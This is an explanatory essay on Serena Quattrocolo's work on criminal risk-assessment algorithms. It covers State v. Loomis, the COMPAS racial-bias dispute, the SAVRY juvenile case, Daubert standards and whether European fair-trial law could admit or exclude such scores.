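# Serena Quattrocolo on Risk-Assessment Algorithms, State v. Loomis and European Criminal Justice

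## Who is Serena Quattrocolo, and how do courts use risk scores?

Serena Quattrocolo is an Italian professor of criminal procedure who studies how evidence produced by software affects the fairness of trials. Much of her work concerns risk-assessment tools, which are structured methods, on paper or in software, for scoring how likely a person is to reoffend, be violent or miss court. Judges in many American states see these scores before sentencing someone or deciding whether to hold them until trial. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a sentencing judge to consult such a score, and the ruling set off a debate in Europe, where few courts had anything similar. Quattrocolo asks whether European law could admit such scores, and on what conditions.

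Quattrocolo took her law degree at Turin in 1999 and her doctorate at Genoa in 2003. According to her curriculum vitae on record at the Università del Piemonte Orientale, she became a full professor there in October 2016 and headed its law and social sciences department from November 2019. She has since returned to Turin. The *People* page of NET4FEU, a research project she leads, lists her as full professor of Italian and European criminal procedure at Turin, and the city's bar association, the Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino, listed her as holding a chair there in its programme for a June 2024 debate, *Linee di trasformazione del processo penale*. In March 2021 the justice ministry, under Marta Cartabia, appointed her to the expert commission that drafted proposals for reforming criminal procedure and penalties. She later sat on ministry working groups on the implementing decrees and on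 digital criminal proceedings.

Her main work on the subject is a book, *Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings*, which Springer published in 2020. One part deals with evidence gathering and another with judicial decisions, including forecasts of violence and reoffending. An earlier article, *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe* (2019), separates three questions that lawyers tend to treat as one: whether the scientific theory behind a model is valid, whether the programmers translated it correctly into an algorithm, and what changes once a machine runs that algorithm by itself. Two articles from 2021 apply this to risk scores. *Sui rapporti tra pena, prevenzione del reato e prova nell'era dei modelli* covers punishment, prevention and proof, while *Forecasting the future while investigating the past* focuses on detention before trial.

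### Why a criminal court needs a forecast

A trial court has to establish what the defendant did. Quattrocolo identifies two points at which most Western systems also require a judgement about what the defendant will do. The first is sentencing, where the weight of that judgement depends on the country's theory of punishment. If punishment is partly meant to protect the public, the judge's attention shifts from the proven offence to possible future ones. The second is before trial, when the judge must estimate whether a suspect who is still presumed innocent will flee, tamper with evidence or commit a serious crime. Flight and tampering threaten the proceedings, while serious crime threatens other people, and research on one kind of risk may not help with the other.

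Quattrocolo criticizes existing law for requiring these forecasts without saying how to make them. Statutes rarely give the judge precise criteria, and early in an investigation the file contains little information. A court that refuses a risk score therefore still has to predict, without help. The tools are meant to provide that help, which is why she takes them seriously even though she doubts many of them.

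Risk assessment has a mostly American history. From the 1870s, reformers in the United States argued for indeterminate sentences, under which boards of experts would decide how long a prisoner stayed in prison. By the 1920s such systems had spread across the states. Boards that released people once they were no longer dangerous needed a way to measure danger. Continental Europe largely kept statutory minimum and maximum sentences, so there was less demand for such measures there. In the 1970s many American critics returned to favouring punishment proportionate to the offence, partly because imprisonment fell so heavily on minorities and the poor, but the 1980s brought new enthusiasm for selectively imprisoning supposed career criminals. By 2021 Quattrocolo, relying on work by the psychiatrist Seena Fazel, counted 39 states with their own tool. She also mentions OASys, which prison and probation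 staff use in England and Wales.

This history has tied risk assessment to incapacitation, which means preventing crime by keeping people locked up. Quattrocolo considers this link a mistake. She argues that assessment measures risk but does not determine how to respond to it, and that it should be used to guide treatment and point offenders towards alternatives to crime. A high score could support drug treatment just as well as a longer sentence.

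### Four generations of tools

Every tool starts from a list of risk factors, features that come before offending and make it more likely. Researchers distinguish them from correlates, which go along with offending but may only be signs of something that has already happened. Static factors, such as age or criminal record, cannot change or can change in only one direction. Dynamic factors, such as employment or drug use, can change in either direction, and some of them are "criminogenic needs", circumstances that may reduce a person's offending if they improve. Protective factors weaken the effect of the others. Quattrocolo finds no evidence that static factors predict offending better than dynamic ones, or the reverse, and thinks a good assessment needs both.

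Until the 1950s the usual method was unstructured clinical judgement. Psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and prison staff interviewed the offender and relied on experience. Two assessors could reach different answers about the same person, and many assessors gave weight to traits with no demonstrated link to crime. Others could not test the method because no one had written down its steps.

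Actuarial tools, which spread in the 1970s, replaced intuition with a fixed rule. Staff scored mostly static items from official records and added up the points to rate a person's risk as low, medium or high. For example, the rule might assign points for each earlier conviction and for being under 25. These tools predicted reoffending more accurately than clinical judgement did, even when both used the same records. But they were better at predicting reoffending than at explaining it, and a score based on past events stays the same however much a person changes. Quattrocolo also cites some critics who argue that using group characteristics carries racial disparities into the score.

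A third generation of tools added criminogenic needs to the assessment. Quattrocolo connects it with structured professional judgement, in which an assessor must consider a researched list of factors but has some discretion in weighing them. Unlike the old clinical interview, this procedure leaves enough of a record for others to validate it. Fourth-generation tools also consider protective factors and matters such as anxiety or self-esteem, which have no strong link with crime but may determine whether treatment works. Quattrocolo sees a shift in interest from estimating future offences towards understanding why people commit them.

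Her scheme is useful as history but a little too simple as a classification. She contrasts actuarial tools, which use static factors, with professional ones, which use dynamic factors. Yet in her English article she calls an American federal tool actuarial even though it scores employment and drug problems. A tool is actuarial if it combines the answers by a fixed rule, whatever the answers are about. A scoring sheet can therefore include circumstances that change without giving the assessor any room for judgement, and it reflects a change only if somebody fills it in again.

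### From the group to the person

All of these methods, when they rest on statistics, share a difficulty that Quattrocolo places at the centre of the debate. Courts decide about individuals using what researchers have observed in groups. This step is known in the literature as "G2I", for group to individual.

If 60 of 100 people with the same risk score later reoffended, 60% is the sensible estimate for a new defendant with that score, provided the defendant resembles the earlier group and the court knows nothing else. The score does not show whether the defendant is more like the 60 who reoffended or the 40 who did not. A judge who treated all 100 as future offenders would be wrong about 40 of them.

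More data improves the estimate of the group's rate but barely reduces the uncertainty about the individual defendant. With 100 cases, the true rate for people with this score could plausibly lie anywhere from about 50% to 69%. With 1,000 cases and the same result, the range shrinks to between 57% and 63%.

The percentage also depends on which group is chosen. Suppose 40 of the original 100 had steady work and 16 of them reoffended, compared with 44 of the 60 without work. A defendant with a job now belongs to a group with a reoffending rate of 40%, and one without a job belongs to a group with a rate of 73%, although the score has not changed. Dividing people by another characteristic would produce other percentages, each correct for its group. Quattrocolo accepts that no tool can include every relevant factor, but she does not think this alone makes a model unreliable.

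Judges who work without statistics face the same problem. A judge who believes that unemployed young men tend to return to court is also reasoning from a group, but using a pattern that nobody has measured. The stronger objection to scores concerns autonomy. Drawing on a 1979 article by the American lawyer Barbara Underwood, Quattrocolo observes that even a very precise forecast leaves a person free to act otherwise, and that accuracy competes with other values in a criminal court, including the presumption of innocence.

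### COMPAS and what the judge sees

The tool at issue in Loomis was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, a private American company that has traded as Equivant since 2017, developed it. In the best-known version, an assessor worked through 137 items, using official records and an interview or a form that the defendant filled in. The items covered earlier arrests, breaches of supervision, schooling, work, drug use, family, friends and attitudes, but not race.

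Only some of the answers are used to calculate the risk scores, while others are used to plan supervision and treatment. The company's guide for practitioners lists five factors in its scale of violent reoffending: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with education and work. It does not disclose how much weight each factor has.

In Wisconsin, the judge received the result in the report that probation staff prepare before sentencing. A bar chart showed three scores from one to ten, for risk before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Scores from one to four count as low, five to seven as medium and eight to ten as high. The scores are ranks, so an eight means that the defendant ranks above roughly 70% of a comparison group the company chose, not that the chance of a new crime is 80%. To learn how often people with an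 eight reoffend, a judge would need a separate study, preferably from the same jurisdiction.

### The dispute over racial bias

In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which made COMPAS notorious. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide on release before trial. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending and got these results.

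| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged again within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Not charged again, but rated medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Charged again, but rated low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated medium or high, and charged again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

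ProPublica based its accusation on the third and fourth rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black defendants who did to have been labeled lower risk.

Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied in July 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, a reanalysis of the Broward County data. They focused on the last row, where a medium or high rating was followed by a new charge at about the same rate in both groups, 63% and 59%, so the rating meant much the same whoever received it. They also reported that the scale ranked people about equally well in each group. In both, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not roughly seven times in ten.

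Both sets of figures are right, and arithmetic explains how. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags must then equal

p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For Black defendants in Broward County this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. For white defendants it gives 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. If Northpointe had adjusted the tool until PPV and FNR were identical for both groups, the first term would still differ, because the recorded reoffending rates differ. Black defendants who did not reoffend would still be wrongly flagged about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan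 and Manish Raghavan had reached a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that no score can satisfy all these ideas of fairness together, except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which error matters. Northpointe's measure tells a judge what a score implies about the defendant. ProPublica measured the chance that someone who would never have reoffended is marked as dangerous anyway, which is what a defendant in that position wants to know. Neither measure can detect bias in the underlying data, which record charges. If the police charge Black residents more readily for the same conduct, that bias is already in p.

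In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that the data were also flawed, because the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changed the racial gap in wrongful flags, but it did change the predictive values on which Northpointe had relied.

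Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared the overall accuracy of COMPAS with that of untrained people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They took 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data and gave volunteers recruited online a short description of each, with age, sex, charge and previous record. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the volunteers' pooled guesses were right 67% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as the volunteers. On Barenstein's corrected rate of reoffending, someone who predicted that no one would reoffend would have been right 64% of the time. That suggests a weakness in COMPAS, and perhaps a greater one in raw accuracy as a measure, because such a person would never identify a dangerous defendant.

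Later evidence is more favourable to the tools. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the original conditions, in which the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the volunteers did clearly worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also did better when both had more risk factors to work from. Sentencing judges usually have this additional information, and they seldom learn whether their forecasts were right.

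## What did State v. Loomis decide, and what does Quattrocolo say it missed?

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that made COMPAS famous among lawyers, began with a plea bargain. Prosecutors in La Crosse believed Eric Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences connected with it. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin allows the judge to count the alleged conduct against the defendant, within the maximum sentence for the offences he has admitted. For Loomis that maximum was seventeen and a half years.

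Probation staff gave the judge a report that included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis as high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning from the state's corrections department that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge, Scott Horne, to consider the scores in sentencing. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his conduct under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

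Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was never meant for decisions about imprisonment, and that a judge looking at the bar chart did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without them. The case went to the state's highest court, which ruled unanimously against Loomis in July 2016.

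### The three claims

Loomis relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. His main claim was based on a defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had found a due process violation where a judge imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence had not seen. Loomis argued that he was in much the same position because Northpointe treated the weights of the factors in its formula as a trade secret.

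The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought the comparison was imperfect. Loomis and the judge had seen the same report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other circumstances made the score misleading.

That reasoning addresses the facts that go into the formula but not the formula itself. Suppose the report had listed twelve arrests when Loomis had only ten. He could have proved the mistake, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether correcting it would lower his score. And if Northpointe had given arrests far too much weight, the score would have been wrong even if the 21 answers were correct.

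The justices had mixed evidence on whether COMPAS worked. New York's criminal justice agency had found its predictions satisfactory in 2012. Reviewers for California's prison system found no sound evidence in 2007 that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second Californian study found it reliable in 2010, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. The justices also said they were in no position to judge the science.

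Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. The court conceded that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders and cannot identify a particular high-risk person. It quoted an example from the corrections department, in which someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and failures under supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the computed score in about one case in ten. The court therefore accepted that a sentence based on the score alone would raise a due-process problem, but it thought that a judge who weighed the score with everything else had more information about the individual.

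The last claim was about gender. The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used it, because the method was secret. Loomis believed that being male raised the score, while the state maintained that the software only compared men with men and women with women. The court declined to settle this, holding that considering gender made the scores more accurate either way and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, since it is hard to know that a feature improves accuracy without knowing what it does. The court left open whether the practice violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination, because Loomis had not argued that it did.

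### What a Wisconsin judge may do with a score

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

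The boundary is thin in practice, because finding that a defendant like Loomis cannot live safely under supervision amounts to deciding to send him to prison. Horne had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because it concluded from the record that he had given the score little or no weight. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that the court had approved considering a score but not relying on one.

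Every report containing a COMPAS assessment must now set out these limits and give the judge five warnings: the company keeps its method secret; the scores describe groups; some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate minority offenders disproportionately high; the comparison sample is national and no one has validated it for Wisconsin; and COMPAS was intended for the corrections department, not the sentencing court. The court expected officials to update the list as research came in.

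Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined in June 2017. The refusal was not a decision on the merits, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Do the warnings work?

An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), made the best-known objection, which is that the warnings tell judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be. A judge reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders, but not which studies or how large the effect was. The judge therefore can't tell from the warning whether to treat a Black defendant's score of eight as a seven or a five, or to ignore it.

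Judges also lack the means to work out the answer. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, even after written briefs and a long hearing. She criticized her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief. A trial judge with a bar chart and a page of cautions is unlikely to understand the tool better than the state's highest court did.

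The comment also drew on psychology. People tend to give more weight to evidence that looks expert and numerical, and a number seen early pulls their later estimates towards it even when they know it is weak, which psychologists call anchoring. Official enthusiasm for the tools adds to their influence. This argument is a prediction from general research on judgement, and nobody had measured how Wisconsin judges responded to the warnings. Still, a court that relies on a warning to make unreliable evidence harmless needs some reason to think the warning changes what readers do.

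The Harvard Law Review comment concluded by favoring stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose makers keep the method secret. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, went further and called for a moratorium on COMPAS at sentencing. She also noted that Northpointe's own employees conducted many of the validation studies in its guide, and that the company's comparison group came from assessments made in 2004 and 2005, several years before Loomis's arrest.

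### Three layers of difficulty

Quattrocolo treats secrecy as one problem among several, while most of these critics treat it as the central one. The three questions in her 2019 article, which she arranges in layers, help show where secrecy fits among them.

The bottom layer is the scientific theory, which Quattrocolo says the relevant scientific community must have validated. The middle layer is the encoding of that theory as an algorithm, by which she means any fixed procedure for turning inputs into a result, even one carried out by hand. Programmers or test designers may encode a sound theory badly, for instance by counting the same fact twice, so somebody must be able to work back from the result to check the encoding. The top layer is automation. A computer runs the procedure far faster and on far more data than a person could, and with some software nobody can reconstruct afterwards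 how the inputs produced the output.

She connects the layers by distinguishing between explaining a result and justifying it. To explain a score, one need only show how the procedure led from these inputs to this output, which requires clear encoding. To justify it, one must also show that the theory is good enough to support the conclusion. If a scoring sheet added two points for every tattoo, anyone could explain why a man with four tattoos scored eight, but the explanation would give a judge no reason to believe that he is dangerous. Publishing the code of such a tool would make it fully transparent without making its scores any better justified.

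Her standard for justification is demanding because it requires the theory to supply a causal relationship between inputs and outputs, yet by her own account actuarial tools predict reoffending better than they explain it. Age at first arrest, for example, may forecast later crime without causing any. If a tool is offered only as a forecast, it seems right to test whether its forecasts come true. Causal evidence becomes necessary when a court wants to use the result to choose a treatment. She softens her demand by saying that she means validity in the sense of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific evidence, which does not require every expert opinion to rest on such a causal relationship.

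### Her criticism of Loomis

In *Sui rapporti tra pena, prevenzione del reato e prova*, Quattrocolo applies this scheme to the case. In her reading, the defence focused on access to the source code, although the main reason to doubt the scores was the criminological theory, not its translation into software. She refers to her 2020 book for the longer argument.

The dispute over the Broward County data supports her on the substance, since outsiders could test the scores without seeing the formula. Even with the code, which would have shown them the weights, they would have needed data on outcomes to judge whether those weights were any good.

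She is less fair to the defence, which did see the issue. According to the judgment, Loomis complained that secrecy prevented him from challenging the tool's scientific validity, and he cited research that questioned its accuracy. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin avoided deciding that point, saying in a footnote that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

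Quattrocolo also criticizes the court. A defendant may accept that a tool works in general and still dispute its result in his own case. To do that, he needs to know how the software reached the result, and she argues that a user manual will not normally tell him. She takes the Wisconsin justices to have thought the manual sufficient. They relied at least as heavily on the printed list of questions and answers, but her objection applies to that too. The manual describes how the tool treats people in general, and the list records the defendant's inputs, but neither shows how the tool got from those inputs to his result. Access to the source code may sometimes show this, but it may not be enough if the software adjusts itself as it learns.

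### The same dispute on paper

Quattrocolo argues that computers are not the underlying problem by comparing Loomis with an unpublished juvenile case that Judge Okun decided in Washington, D.C., in 2018. The tool in that case, SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth), consists of a manual and paper forms, with no software. The defence still challenged it on much the same grounds as in Loomis, questioning its risk factors and the use of group data to judge an individual.

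Sinha's *Junk Science at Sentencing* (2021) describes what appears to be the same case in more detail. T.K., aged seventeen, had pleaded guilty to a felony. The prosecutor and the probation agency both supported probation until the day before sentencing, when a court-ordered psychological evaluation rated him a high risk for violence. They then asked the judge to commit him to the youth rehabilitation agency, which could have meant years in secure detention instead of college.

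SAVRY has 24 risk factors. The evaluator rates each one low, moderate or high, for zero, one or two points, and then gives an overall rating. T.K.'s evaluator counted some of his behaviour more than once by entering it under several headings. She also added up the elevated factors wrongly. Her own data supported a low rating, or at most a moderate one.

The defence argued both that SAVRY was unreliable in general and that the evaluator had misapplied it. In the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), Blase Kearney, a lawyer at the local public defender's office, describes what seems to be this litigation. Courts in the city had used the tool since 2004, and no one had challenged it. When the defence looked for the research behind it, they found two studies of its effectiveness, one twenty years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis.

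The accounts differ on what the judge decided. Kearney says he ruled that the tool was not validated well enough to be admissible. In Quattrocolo's narrower account, the court did not decide whether SAVRY was valid in general, because the government had not taken part and no one had argued the other side. It did find the results unreliable in this case, she says, and ordered a new decision on the sentence that ignored the report and every document relying on it. Sinha also describes a finding about this particular evaluation, saying that its conclusion did not follow from its data and that the judge chose not to rely on it. The narrower reading is safer, and it fits the prosecutor's role if the prosecution asked for detention but did not defend the tool.

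Quattrocolo's text contains two slips. She calls the court the "Supreme Court" of the District of Columbia, but the District's family division is part of the Superior Court, as the title page of that court's *2018 Family Court Annual Report* (2019) shows. The Superior Court is a trial court, which helps explain why Sinha describes a judge examining the score before passing sentence, not a higher court sending a sentence back. Quattrocolo also places Rule 702, on expert testimony, in the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, but it is in the Federal Rules of Evidence.

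The comparison supports her point about theory, since the lawyers could question SAVRY's scientific basis even though it has no code to disclose. It also shows how much secrecy matters. T.K.'s lawyers found the double counting and the faulty addition because they could see how the evaluator had filled in the form. If COMPAS had made the same mistakes, Loomis would have seen only three bars showing high risk scores.

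### What the Daubert test would ask

Quattrocolo's remedy is to treat a risk score as scientific evidence and apply the Daubert test to it. The US Supreme Court devised the test for expert scientific testimony and extended it to technical evidence in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). The table applies the test's five criteria to COMPAS as it stood when the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled.

| Criterion | Question for a risk tool | COMPAS in 2016 |
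|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone compared its forecasts with what people later did? | Yes in New York and California, but not in Wisconsin |
| Peer review and publication | Have other researchers examined the method in print? | They had published studies of the scores, but the weights were secret |
| Error rate | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Researchers disputed the answer, especially for Black defendants |
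| Standards | Do fixed rules govern scoring, training and updating? | The company had a guide, but Californian reviewers in 2007 found no sound evidence of consistent scoring |
| General acceptance | Do specialists accept it for this purpose? | Many did for supervision and treatment, but the corrections department warned against using it to set sentences |

COMPAS could have been defended on most of these criteria, but only weakly on the last, because being accepted for planning treatment does not make it accepted for deciding how long someone stays in prison. Quattrocolo notes that defendants could use the same criteria to expose discriminatory effects, factors with no real link to crime, double counting and a poor fit between the group and the individual.

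Daubert's error-rate factor needs some adaptation for risk scores. An expert's statement that a bullet came from a particular gun is true or false, but a score that puts someone in a group with a 60% reoffending rate does not become false if that person does not reoffend. A court can check whether about 60% of the group reoffended, or it can choose a cut-off score and count the wrong predictions above and below it. If it uses a cut-off, it has to consider which kind of mistake matters more. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about that, and Daubert offers no guidance on it.

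For Quattrocolo, the test's advantage is that judges in many countries already know how to question an expert's theory, whereas their approach to new software is unpredictable. She wants arguments about criminological validity to stay within this framework so that disputes about code don't obscure them.

### The gap at sentencing

Quattrocolo concludes that risk tools cannot escape the rules on scientific evidence anywhere, but this is wrong about sentencing in the United States, where the Daubert test comes from. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1101, the rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing, and section 911.01 of the Wisconsin Statutes contains a similar exception. This is why the Wisconsin justices could leave Loomis's Daubert argument unanswered. The judge in T.K.'s case recognized the same limit but held a hearing on the tool's reliability anyway,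 which he was allowed but not required to do.

The exception matters a great deal because, as Sinha points out, more than 95% of American defendants plead guilty and go straight to sentencing, where the filter on unreliable science does not apply. She proposes extending Rule 702 to sentencing so that the prosecution or a probation officer would have to satisfy it before using scientific evidence to argue for a harsher punishment, though a defendant asking for leniency would not.

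A wrong score adds nothing useful to a judge's knowledge, and T.K. nearly lost his liberty because of one. That is the reply to those who would object that judges should have as much information as possible at sentencing, which was the Wisconsin court's own reason for admitting COMPAS. A harder objection is that Rule 702 often fails to keep bad science out of trials, so it may do no better at sentencing. T.K.'s hearing shows that the rule can work when able lawyers have the money to find an expert and the judge is willing to listen, though Sinha admits that few defendants have these advantages.

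Quattrocolo's proposal would therefore require a change in American law, although she presents it as following from existing rules. It may suit continental Europe better. In Italy, Germany and Spain, the trial court usually decides guilt and sentence together and gives reasons for both, so there is no separate American-style sentencing hearing where the rules of evidence do not apply.

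## Can a risk score inform a sentence under European and Italian law?

When deciding an adult's guilt and sentence, an Italian court may not commission an expert to forecast whether the defendant will reoffend. Elsewhere in Europe, whether a risk score can inform a sentence depends on national law, European Union law and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. Quattrocolo would exclude any score that nobody can verify afterwards. A verifiable score would still have to pass the same scientific test as other expert evidence.

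### Why European sentencing differs

The American boards that decided when to release prisoners had critics from the start. Quattrocolo recalls the critics' complaint that indeterminate sentences shifted power from legislatures and judges to administrators not bound by the principles of criminal law. Critics also objected that such sentences punished people more for their character than for what they had freely chosen to do. Quattrocolo attributes the different outcome in Europe to a different view of legality, the principle that a penalty must be based in law. Where a statute sets a range of two to six years, a forecast can at most move the sentence within that range.

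Several European countries, including Germany and Italy, distinguish punishment, which responds to guilt for a proven offence, from security measures, which respond to the danger a person poses. In principle, a forecast should inform only security measures. Quattrocolo concedes that the distinction has become blurred and that Italian courts also consider dangerousness when setting punishment. The European Court of Human Rights observed in *M. v. Germany* (2009) that the same measure may be treated as prevention in one country and as an additional penalty in another.

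In her 2019 article, Quattrocolo adds that guilty pleas have made American sentencing more bureaucratic. Because few cases go to trial, judges exercise most of their discretion at the sentencing hearing, and busy courts want efficient ways to manage data about defendants. Most European countries allow some negotiation, but a trial with oral evidence and argument remains the usual course there.

Her last explanation is less convincing. She contrasts Europe's commitment to rehabilitation with the American turn to "just deserts", which she thinks increased imprisonment and so the demand for computer models to manage it. But a judge who punishes people according to what they deserve looks back at the offence and has no reason to want a forecast. The revival of selective incapacitation, which she stresses in her later history, explains the demand better. A commitment to rehabilitation is also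 not a reason to reject risk tools, since she favours using them to plan treatment.

### Discretion without arbitrariness

Quattrocolo argues that algorithms are opposed to arbitrariness but not necessarily to discretion, in reply to the many lawyers who fear that software will take decisions out of judges' hands. A fixed procedure reduces the influence of personal bias, mental shortcuts and chance circumstances. Whether it also removes discretion depends on what the law tells the judge to do with the result, not on whether a computer produced it. A statute that required six extra months for every point on a paper form would leave the judge no discretion. But a judge who is free to reject a computer's score still has discretion in law, even if the score influences her more than she realises.

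Quattrocolo considers the objection that discretion is dangerous when someone's liberty is at stake, and that artificial intelligence might judge better. She asks what "better" would mean. Even a basic system can be more consistent, but she doubts that consistency is the right measure. In her view, crime is a social construct, and the community's need to understand and accept a court's decision matters more than consistency.

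This puts too much weight on acceptance. A community may readily accept harsh sentences for an unpopular minority, and a defendant who gets twice the sentence of someone in the same position has grounds for complaint even if nobody else objects. Inconsistency is also one of the main signs outsiders can use to detect arbitrary decisions. A better argument for discretion is that no list of factors is complete. Two defendants can match on everything a tool records and still differ in something that matters, and the judge must be able to take that difference into account.

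Quattrocolo does not oppose automation in principle. In *Per un’intelligenza artificiale utile al giudizio penale* (2021), she asks whether software could handle certain minor offences punishable by a fine. Her model is the Italian penal order, under which a judge convicts on the prosecutor's file without first hearing the defendant. A program would check the elements of the offence, rule out defences and propose the statistically most likely penalty, less a fixed discount. If the defendant objected, the order would lapse and he would recover his full rights of defence.

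She admits that the program's output would not be a judicial decision unless a judge validated and signed it, and she insists that judging must remain a human activity. The proposal depends on the defendant being able to cancel the result by objecting. A defendant with a high risk score at sentencing cannot do this, so he needs another way to contest the score.

### From equality of arms to exclusion

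Quattrocolo finds that protection in equality of arms, the Article 6 requirement that each side have a real chance to present its case and contest the other's evidence. She cites *Brandstetter v. Austria* (1991), in which a wine merchant faced several prosecutions. In one of them, a senior prosecutor sent the appeal court observations that the defence never received. The Strasbourg court found a violation because both sides must be able to know and comment on what the other submits. The defendant may have been able to respond indirectly to arguments that appeared in a judgment, but the court held that this was not enough.

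Her other case, *Martinie v. France* (2006), was a non-criminal case in which a school accountant had to answer to France's audit court for public money. State counsel could attend the closed hearing and address the judges, but the accountant could not.

Quattrocolo takes from these cases the idea that each party must have a real and equivalent chance of persuading the judge. A theoretical right to object is not enough. She argues that if the prosecution relies on a computed score and nobody can reconstruct how the software reached it, the defence has no arguments against the calculation. The defendant is equally helpless whether the software's design or a trade secret prevents the reconstruction. She concludes that the court must do without the evidence. She presents this as a hope and a "possible" exclusionary rule, and does not claim that Strasbourg has already adopted it.

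By Quattrocolo's own account of Loomis, defence lawyers can attack the theory behind a tool without seeing its code, so it goes too far to say that they have no arguments. They do lose the means of finding an error in the individual case, such as the faulty addition in T.K.'s assessment. That loss is serious, but it supports a more limited argument than hers.

Equality is also an awkward basis for the rule. The Austrian prosecutor knew something that the defence did not, whereas software that is opaque by design leaves the prosecutor, the defence and the judge equally ignorant. Arguably the prosecution still has an advantage, because it benefits from a high score without having to explain it, while the defence has to answer it. But *Brandstetter* also recognises a right to adversarial proceedings, which Quattrocolo relies on less. That right is a stronger basis because it concerns whether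 the defendant could comment meaningfully on the evidence, even if the prosecutor understood it no better.

### Would Strasbourg require exclusion?

The European Court of Human Rights has mostly declined to make rules of evidence. In *Schenk v. Switzerland* (1988), it accepted a conviction based partly on an unlawfully recorded telephone call. It said that admissibility was primarily a matter for national law and that its own task was to decide whether the trial as a whole had been fair. Quattrocolo acknowledges this approach in her 2019 article, citing *Svetina v. Slovenia* (2018). For the court, using a piece of evidence automatically makes a trial unfair only in narrow circumstances, such as when the police obtained a confession by torture.

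Even *Brandstetter* contains a passage unhelpful to Quattrocolo's argument. The Strasbourg court rejected the merchant's further complaint that the Austrian courts had refused to appoint another expert. It held that a fair trial does not require judges to appoint more experts at the defence's request whenever the first one supports the prosecution.

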